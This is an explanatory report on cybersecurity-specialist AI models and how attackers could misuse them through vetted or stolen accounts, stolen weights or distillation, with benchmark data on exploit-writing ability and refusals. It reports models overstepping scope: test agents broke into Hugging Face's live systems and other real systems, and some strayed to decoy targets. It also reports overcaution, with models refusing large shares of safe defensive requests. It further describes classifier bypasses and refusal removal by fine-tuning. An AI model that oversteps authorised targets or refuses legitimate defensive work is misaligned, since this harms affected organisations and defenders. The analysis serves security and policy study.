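# Defensive AI specialists as offensive tools when stolen or misused

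## What defensive AI specialists are and how attackers could get them

A defensive AI specialist is a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) that its developer has adapted, or released with fewer restrictions, for defensive work in computer security or biology. Security teams use such models to find and fix software flaws before criminals or hostile states discover them. Biologists use the models for work such as drug design. Two early examples came in April 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure critical software, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security professionals. Newer versions soon followed, and by November OpenAI had released four cybersecurity models that year, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026).

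Developers do not sell these models to everyone, because the skill that lets a security team find and fix a flaw also lets an attacker break in through it. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic gives this as its reason for blocking most security work on the models it sells to the general public. A specialist lacks some of those blocks, so an attacker would want it for much the same reason a defender does.

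### Weights, refusals and classifiers

A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a narrower set of tasks or behaviours. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction as much as building a model from scratch.

Developers put restraints both in a model's weights and outside them. A refusal is the model's own trained decision not to answer a request, and it goes wherever the weights go. A blocking classifier is a separate program that screens requests or answers and stops the risky ones. It runs beside the model, on machines the developer controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes both, along with the slower safeguard of analyzing past use for patterns of abuse. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets its own to stop many requests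 that are probably harmless, in the hope that fewer harmful ones get through.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone do what they are not authorised to do. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real and that someone can reach it. An exploit is a working program or input that uses the flaw to achieve an attacker's goal. For example, a vending machine might return the coin but still drop the chocolate bar if a customer presses "cancel" at a certain moment. That fault is the vulnerability. An engineer who triggers it once in front of the owner has given a proof of concept. A reliable routine for emptying the whole machine is an exploit. The demonstration and the routine use the same fault, and how much work it takes to get from one to the other depends on the machine.

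### Three ways to make a specialist

The simplest way to make a defensive specialist is to remove some of the safeguards around an existing model without changing the model itself. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched together in June 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable for general sale with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic released Mythos, without the cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to bypass them. More than 95% of ordinary Fable sessions triggered no classifier, and in those sessions the two products performed effectively alike.

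Anthropic can also lift one set of safeguards and leave another in place, as it planned to do for biology researchers, who would still face the cybersecurity blocks. The current pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, works the same way. On a benchmark of scientific work listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos scores 75.3% and Fable scores 74.6%, a gap the company attributes to Fable's safeguards. If the public product and the restricted one share their weights, a thief who copied the public product's weights would have both models.

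OpenAI has changed the model's weights. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often and to take on new tasks, including working out what compiled software does without seeing its source code. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows why removing the outside guardrails was not enough. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its outside guardrails on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol, completed 95.0%.

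The test counts answers whether or not they would work, and it covers the most sensitive requests in the field. Outside guardrails interfere with more ordinary defensive work, so OpenAI removes them for approved defenders. But on the requests tested, nearly all of Sol's refusals came from its weights, and further training removed nearly all of them. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6-Cyber are both permissive variants, meaning versions that answer security or biology requests that the public version refuses. They differ in whether the missing restrictions were mainly in the model's weights or in outside guardrails.

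OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a successor in November 2026 with a different kind of training, meant to keep the model within the scope a researcher sets. Riley describes the test, which surrounds a hard assignment with decoy services that are deliberately easy to break into and counts any attack on a decoy as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber strayed in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This is a real improvement against a model straying from its task, but it should help much less against a customer who lies about which targets are authorised.

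A developer can also offer an output-only service, which runs the model on a fixed task and gives the customer only the result. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model and can try to steer it, so a product that returns a patch or a security alert carries much less risk. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, scans a customer's code and lists each flaw with a category, a severity rating and a suggested fix, but gives the customer no way to ask the underlying model for an exploit.

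An attacker could still use a list of unrepaired flaws, either by stealing it or by scanning someone else's code to produce one. However, they would have to turn each flaw into an attack without the specialist's help.

### Four routes to misuse

The attacker may be a customer. Access to permissive variants depends on a verified access program, in which the developer checks who a user is before loosening safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as shifting its effort from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. Someone who passes these checks and then attacks a company is still using the developer's machines, so the developer can usually read the requests and close the account. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic for Mythos models by default for safety monitoring.

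Developers' monitoring has gaps. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no record of requests and answers. Anthropic lets eligible customers keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2 until it can offer a replacement that runs automated monitoring on records in the customer's own storage. OpenAI has warned that it may limit permissive models under zero data retention, and that it has less information about the user and their purpose when a request arrives through another company's platform.

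On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals. According to Anthropic, it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A developer can evidently withdraw a hosted model worldwide at short notice, even when it cannot identify the people it wants to exclude. But it cannot take back what users have already saved, so an exploit on an attacker's disk keeps working until someone fixes the flaw and the owners of the affected machines install the fix.

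An intruder with a stolen or shared account uses access that the developer approved for someone else. The intruder's activity appears under the approved user's name and may look much like the work of a penetration tester (someone a company hires to attack its own systems). Developers therefore try to tie accounts to something harder to pass around than a password. OpenAI has required hardware security keys on individual accounts in Daybreak, its program for defenders, since September 2026. Riley adds that requests to GPT-6 Cyber through the programming interface must come from approved networks by default.

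Account sharing already happens on a large scale with ordinary models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and a grey market of proxies that hide where requests come from. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and that whenever the company banned an account, another replaced it. Losing a verified account should set attackers back more, because they must then pass the vetting themselves or steal access from another approved user.

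If an attacker steals the model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor its use or stop it by closing accounts. The thief runs the model on their own hardware, where the developer has no logs or classifiers. The stolen model keeps its trained refusals, but the thief can weaken them by fine-tuning, and GPT-5.6-Cyber already has few. The copy never expires, but the thief has to find the computing power to run it, and it won't improve unless they can improve it themselves.

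The last route is to imitate the specialist through distillation, which means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly doing it to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The developer can learn a lot about the copying while it is happening. Anthropic traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and when it released a new model, it saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Once the imitator has trained the copy, the developer has no control over it. The copy probably lacks the original's safeguards, and if its owner publishes the weights, anyone can run it.

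Anthropic has a stake in this accusation because it competes with these companies, and it used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. But the NSA, CISA and FBI have since made the same accusation, and say that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

It is harder to say how much offensive skill such a copy inherits. The agencies' list of skills for Moonshot's campaign includes software engineering and mathematics but not security. Fable's classifiers sent both cybersecurity requests and requests they recognised as distillation to a weaker model, so an imitator working from the public product should have collected little direct instruction in writing exploits. It could still have gained general programming skill, and a model that understands code well is partway to finding flaws in it. An imitator with a stolen account on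 a permissive variant would meet fewer of these obstacles. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

### How much changes hands, and for how long

Each route should be judged by how much offensive ability the attacker gains and how long that ability matters. The gain is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with a tool than with the best available alternative. A real failure of safeguards can provide almost no uplift. The export controls of June 2026 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. They had the model identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models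 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product and had a strong interest in this result, but comparing a model with the available alternatives is the right way to measure uplift.

The timing of an attacker's access matters because attackers and defenders are looking for the same flaws. Anthropic said it restricted the release of Mythos to give defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. An early research campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Riley reports that Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of them. Each is useful to an attacker until Mozilla fixes it. An attacker could therefore do more damage with a week on a stolen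 account just after a new specialist is released than with a full copy of the weights a year later, if by then the easy flaws have been fixed and equally capable models are free to download.

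## How much of cyber defence is also attack

Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, but finding flaws is only one part of defending a network. Security teams also read logs, take malicious programs apart, check which reported flaws are real, repair them and try to break into their own systems. These tasks range from ones that are nearly useless to an attacker to ones that attackers do themselves. The danger of a stolen AI specialist depends largely on which of them it does well.

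### Defensive work, task by task

Log analysis helps an attacker least. A security team keeps records of logins, network connections and running programs, and searches them for signs of an intruder. This depends largely on knowing what is normal on that particular network, and an outsider has neither the records nor that knowledge. Sorting alerts by urgency also often depends on inside information. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that checked 9,967 cloud security findings rated high severity and changed the rating of 75% of them. About half of its verdicts relied on evidence from beyond the affected component, which an outsider would rarely have. An attacker could ask a log-analysis model which actions stand out in a log, but this would only help them avoid detection after they had found another way in.

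Many organisations are short of this skill. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that authorised attack teams from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gained deep control of the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. The other needed better log analysis, and a model that provided it would have been of little use to the attackers.

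Even so, defenders can have trouble getting a model to help. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026) reports that frontier models then refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, so the company switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A likely reason is that attack records contain the attacker's commands and code, which look suspicious to a classifier no matter who sends them.

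Malware analysis is more useful to an attacker. Its central skill is reverse engineering, the analysis of compiled software without its source code. Defenders reverse engineer malware to learn how it spreads and how to remove it, but attackers can use the same skill to find vulnerabilities in ordinary commercial software. Claude Mythos Preview could do this for attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that it developed exploits for closed-source software. Other parts of malware analysis, such as writing rules to detect the same malware elsewhere, mainly help defenders. The job doesn't require writing new malware, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept that task blocked even for approved users of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

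Attackers and defenders do nearly the same work to find flaws. But defenders must find and repair every serious weakness, as Saebo and colleagues point out, while an attacker may need only one that the defenders missed. The attacker must then exploit it, which the research group Epoch AI treats as a separate capability.

Defenders also have to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, because software maintainers have little time for false alarms. The most convincing confirmation is a proof of concept, and making one is the first step in defensive work that produces something an attacker could use directly.

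Attackers have no reason to write patches, since they want flaws to stay open, but a published patch shows them what was wrong before every owner has installed it. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn flaws that were known but not yet widely patched into exploits. In its coverage of GPT-5.6-Cyber, The Hacker News (2026) describes attackers already using AI to write exploits for newly disclosed flaws, which leaves defenders less time to install each fix.

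Penetration testers find a way into a network, move from machine to machine and try to reach something valuable. The main differences from a crime are the owner's consent and the final report, and the tools work just as well without either. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", AI-driven attack software designed for authorised testing. One of these frameworks, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

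According to the NCSC, these frameworks exploit no new weaknesses and give the typical attacker no new capability, but they make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers pair them with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. A stolen frontier specialist would probably make the same frameworks much more effective. OpenAI quotes Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, who said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort, partly because it reasoned more accurately about the constraints on real exploits.

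In May 2026, OpenAI divided these tasks between two models. Axios reports that one version of GPT-5.5 helped approved defenders understand unfamiliar code and review patches, while GPT-5.5-Cyber was for writing proofs of concept and running simulated attacks. Whether OpenAI was right to assign proofs of concept to the second model depends on how much of an attack a proof of concept contains.

### How close a proof of concept comes to an attack

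CyberDualEval, which Saebo and colleagues released in November 2026, is a test designed to measure this. It contains 430 tasks, most of them built on real flaws from public collections and a few on puzzles from hacking contests. Each task has three phases, and the model starts afresh in each. In the analysis phase, it receives a program's source code and must find and explain a flaw. In the proof-of-concept phase, it also receives a description of the flaw and must produce a minimal demonstration. In the exploit phase, it receives the same material but must achieve an attacker's goal, such as running its own code on the target or retrieving private information.

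Each phase produces a different result for CVE-2016-5399, a publicly documented flaw in the programming language PHP. In the analysis phase, researchers learn that PHP handles certain errors badly and can therefore write data outside the memory set aside for it. The proof of concept causes a crash, which confirms the explanation but gives nobody control of the machine. The exploit gives whoever runs it remote control of a server.

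In this case the proof of concept leaves most of the attacker's work undone, but other proofs of concept leave almost none. For example, when a flaw lets an outsider run commands on a server, the natural way to prove it is to run a harmless command, which an attacker only has to replace with a harmful one. Saebo and colleagues therefore rate each proof of concept on a four-level Task Weaponization Score, which estimates how much work it would take to turn a minimal demonstration into real misuse.

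| Level | What the proof of concept provides | Who could finish the attack | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw exists and is reachable, such as a crash | An expert exploit developer, after major new research | 99 (23.0%) |
| 2 | A limited effect that the attacker controls | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | 58 (13.5%) |
| 3 | A clearly dangerous ability that still needs adapting to a target | An experienced offensive security engineer | 80 (18.6%) |
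| 4 | The attack itself, or one that needs only mechanical changes | A competent engineer or even a basic operator | 193 (44.9%) |

Almost two-thirds of the tasks are at levels 3 and 4. The share in everyday defensive work is probably lower, because nearly a third of the tasks come from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, where the researchers chose flaws that people had already shown to be exploitable. Still, "proof of concept" covers both harmless crashes and finished attacks, so a rule that treats them the same will often be wrong.

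The levels depend on the judgement of three security experts, who had an average of more than five years' experience. Any two of them chose the same level for a task only 52.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.615. A common rule of thumb treats values below about 0.67 as too low even for tentative conclusions. The experts agreed more often on whether a task belonged above or below the line between levels 2 and 3, with pairs of ratings matching 82.4% of the time. The level of any single task is therefore doubtful, but the broad split between less and more dangerous demonstrations is more reliable.

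Saebo and colleagues also tested the scale by experiment. They asked two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, to write exploits both with and without a working proof of concept to start from. In both conditions the model had the source code and a description of the flaw. At the two higher levels, the models succeeded on the following numbers of tasks:

| | DeepSeek, without | DeepSeek, with | MiMo, without | MiMo, with |
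|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 (24 tasks) | 14 | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| Level 4 (27 tasks) | 15 | 26 | 21 | 26 |

At level 4, both models succeeded almost every time once they had the proof of concept, as one would expect if the demonstration is already close to an attack. At level 3, DeepSeek's three extra successes could easily be chance, but MiMo's seven are harder to dismiss. Both models also did much less work to reach an exploit at both levels when they had a proof of concept. Neither model produced a working exploit for any of the nine level 1 tasks that the researchers added for this experiment, but the researchers had no exploit for those tasks either, so some may be impossible.

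The results without a proof of concept matter more for a stolen model. MiMo wrote a working exploit for 21 of the 27 level 4 flaws from only the source code and a description. A developer's service can protect people from attackers who have no capable model of their own by refusing to supply proofs of concept, but an attacker who has a model this good can have it write the exploit without one. The flaws in this experiment were already public, though, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

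### What public models refuse, and what they can do

Developers could in principle allow the harmless demonstrations and refuse the dangerous ones. To see whether they do, Saebo and colleagues put all 1,290 requests, three for each task, to ten models. Seven were closed, meaning available only through a company's service, and three were open-weight. The researchers counted requests for analysis and for proofs of concept at level 1 or 2 as safe (587 in total), and the other 703 as risky.

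Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. These five refused every request for a proof of concept, however harmless. GPT-6 Astra otherwise did well, refusing only five of the 430 requests for analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of those requests, so it often would not look for a flaw in code the user supplied.

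The other two closed models were more lenient but no better at telling the cases apart. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk proofs of concept and 13% of the higher-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk ones (93%) than of the higher-risk ones (76%).

99.5% of the closed models' refusals came from the companies' filters rather than the models themselves. The models might have refused these requests anyway if the filters hadn't acted first. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused almost all of OpenAI's advanced requests even with its outside guardrails off. Some filters acted late. Opus 4.8 read and wrote an average of almost 250,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models work in) before a filter stopped it. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace when the refusal came.

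A classifier can't easily tell a maintainer's request for a proof of concept from a thief's, because the two look much the same. Asking users for their reasons doesn't solve this. When Saebo and colleagues added a plausible legitimate purpose to the requests, three of the five models they tested barely changed their behaviour, while Opus 5.5 became stricter with safe requests and Terra became more willing to grant risky ones. This is one reason developers have started checking who their users are.

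The three open-weight models were DeepSeek, MiMo and GLM 5.3, and each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests. Because they refused so few, their results show how far the two kinds of skill overlap. Saebo and colleagues could automatically check the answers to 401 requests, and on these the models succeeded at 62–68% of the safe requests and 59–64% of the risky ones.

These models were about as good at the dangerous work as at the harmless work, so their abilities alone would not hold an attacker back. Similar scores do not prove that finding a flaw and exploiting one take identical skills. The figures come from a single run of each request, and the researchers chose which tasks to check partly for ease of checking, so a difference of a few points means little.

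### Offensive skill as a by-product of better coding

CyberDualEval uses known flaws, so it is hard to tell whether a model is showing skill or remembering the answer. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic avoided that problem by having Mythos Preview look for flaws that nobody had reported. Their method was simple. They put the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and left it to read and experiment. It returned either nothing or a bug report with a proof of concept. Anthropic found thousands of flaws this way that the model rated as high or critical severity. In a sample of 198 reports, human experts agreed with the model's exact severity rating 89% of the time.

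One of these was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It would let an outsider repeatedly crash a machine over the network. The crash that confirms such a flaw is also the attack, at least for someone who only wants to take a service offline. Anthropic ran its method on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, and these runs also produced several dozen other findings.

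Mythos Preview differed most from its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, in its ability to exploit the flaws it found. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in part of the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla fixed in the next version. In several hundred attempts, it turned them into working exploits only twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model produced working exploits 181 times and got partway another 29 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks worried Anthropic more than the model's skill at finding flaws.

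According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do this. They write that the skills "emerged" from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model may still have learned about security from its training data, since any large collection of code and technical writing will contain a great deal about flaws. Outsiders cannot check how much of the skill came from that data without access to it.

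The explanation is plausible, though, because another general-purpose model soon reached a similar level. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, simulated a company network on which a complete attack took 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. Within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished it in 2 of 10. If attack skill does come with general coding ability, a developer cannot avoid it by training a model only to defend, because a model that is good enough at repairing software can probably also attack it.

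The same skill also reduces how much expertise an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine, left it working overnight, and had a complete exploit in the morning. On the Task Weaponization Score, a level 1 flaw is relatively safe because only an expert could turn it into an attack. It becomes less safe if the attacker's model can do some of the expert's work.

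Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end. They compare these models to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. When fuzzers were new, people worried that they would help attackers. They did, but fuzzers have since become a standard defensive tool. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. When they wrote, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

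Repairs have sped up since then. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency's Dave Chismon had already argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Attackers and defenders may have the same skill available but be unable to use it equally quickly.

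### Whether exploiting still lags behind finding

Some models have been much better defenders than attackers. In March 2026, only a month before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported tests which suggested that the GPT-5.6 models were also better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Sol, the strongest of these models, and the cheaper Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but they could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves.

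OpenAI argued that this gap justified releasing the models widely because it gave defenders a chance to repair systems first. The company therefore had an interest in finding a gap, though it also warned that the gap might narrow. Earlier figures for GPT-5.5 also suggest a gap. VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* reports that the model reproduced 81.8% of the known flaws on one benchmark but built working exploits for only about 26% of those on another. The benchmarks use different flaws, so comparing these figures gives only a rough idea of the gap's size.

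The UK AI Security Institute's results support OpenAI's description of GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also show how quickly the next models overtook it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the hardest simulated network it had built. Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Both Astra models are general-purpose, not security specialists like GPT-6 Cyber.

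Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The institute planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models started with a connection to the network but no login details. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the company's research division. They received no other instructions, and no human helped them.

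The institute reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in earlier tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the best single run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

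The models had several advantages that a real attacker might lack. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI defenders were watching or responding, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. A Windows feature that protects login credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Such a network gives an attacker fewer ways in but is easier to navigate.

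The institute also made a router error when setting up the network, which let the models reach protected internal systems that should have been out of reach at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says the models effectively began with a foothold in the network. The test is therefore better evidence of what they can do once inside a network than of whether they can break in from the internet. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

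The safeguards were also off, so the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do, but a much better guide to what a thief could do with a stolen copy after weakening its refusals. The institute also thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two models' cyber abilities.

In July, OpenAI said its best models could not complete an attack on a hardened target without help. By November, its newer models had done so in every completed run of this test, so that part of the gap has closed, at least where no defenders are active. A smaller gap remains, since even strong models find many more flaws than they can exploit. For example, Mythos Preview failed to produce a working exploit for a serious flaw it had found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps different customers' programs apart in a cloud data centre.

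Results for GPT-6 Astra are also uneven. OpenAI reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the score fell to 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another exploit benchmark. The recent flaws may be harder, or the model may have remembered some of the older ones.

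In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing firm Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so the best-protected systems may still be beyond a model working alone. However, Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra has found exploitable and previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself.

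Many real targets are much easier than that. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. An attacker may not need a model that can write new exploits if the target organisation is carelessly protected.

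A human attacker could also achieve more with a model than these tests show. The UK institute did not measure how much the Astra models would help a person carrying out an attack, but it said that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the model could each improve the results. A well-funded group that stole such a model could supply all three.

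## What security fine-tuning changes, and which safeguards stay with the weights

Security fine-tuning can add skill to a model and make it refuse less, which makes a stolen copy more capable and easier to use. It can also train the model to attack only the targets its user has authorised, which mainly prevents accidents.

### How much skill the training adds

OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026 and reserved its main new skill, reverse engineering, for vetted professionals. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model released that September, could do much of this work even with its ordinary safeguards on. It scored 62.5% on SRE-Bench, a reverse engineering test, and 88.0% with its safeguards relaxed, according to a Korean analysis of OpenAI's published results, *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (Park, 2026).

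OpenAI designed the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to reduce unnecessary refusals, then released an update that was also more capable. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that the update scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for the general GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, the update scored 39.5% and the general model 25.95%. Some of the ExploitGym gain may come from fewer refusals, since a model that declines a task scores nothing on it. OpenAI has since moved to a new implementation of ExploitGym, so these ExploitGym scores are not comparable with later ones.

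The results for GPT-5.6-Cyber were mixed. OpenAI found that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is built on, at ExploitGym and at finding serious new flaws in open-source software. But Sol did better on a test that also graded the written report, which OpenAI attributes to the specialist's shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit writing, when each model could take 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. The specialist tends to reason longer than Sol, so some of its advantage elsewhere may come from using more computing power.

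GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November, is GPT-6 Astra with further security training. OpenAI reported that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a 51% relative improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1%. Astra scored 42.4% without the security training after OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from the newer general model.

Park collected the following scores from OpenAI's announcement and its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model:

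| Test | What the model has to do | Astra, relaxed safeguards | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| Web penetration test | Find flaws in web applications without source code | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineer compiled programs, meeting all six goals | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| ExploitGym | Turn a given flaw into a working exploit | 42.4% | 48.5% |
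| ExploitGym, hardened | Do the same with common protections switched on | 29.7% | 36.9% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | Exploit recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| RemoteExploitBench | Attack an application over a network through a known flaw | 0.0% | 94.7% |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware | 96 of 288 | 90 of 288 |
| ExpertSWE | Complete long software engineering tasks unrelated to security | 83.2% | 83.0% |

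On the first six tests, the security training added between about 2 and 8 percentage points. These gains are slightly uncertain because OpenAI's system card does not state whether Astra's safeguards were on for some of the tests. Park assumes OpenAI had relaxed them, because other Astra scores in the card match scores recorded with relaxed safeguards. If the safeguards were on, refusals could explain part of the gains.

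Astra solved six more FrontierCyber tasks than the specialist, GPT-6 Cyber, a difference small enough to be chance. Riley reports that Irregular, which ran the test, found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. This matters because real intrusions are usually long and involve many steps. But Astra was already good at such tasks, succeeding 59% of the time on average in Irregular's tests of long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges.

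OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and developed working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same research setup. The difference combines the effect of the security training with that of a newer general model, and separating the two would require a run with Astra.

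### Why refusals matter more than the added skill

The only very large gap in the table is on RemoteExploitBench. For this test, OpenAI set up applications such as GitLab and PostgreSQL with known flaws in a controlled environment and asked the models to attack them from outside. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which implies that there were about 19. Astra refused every task, even with relaxed safeguards, so its score of zero doesn't measure its ability.

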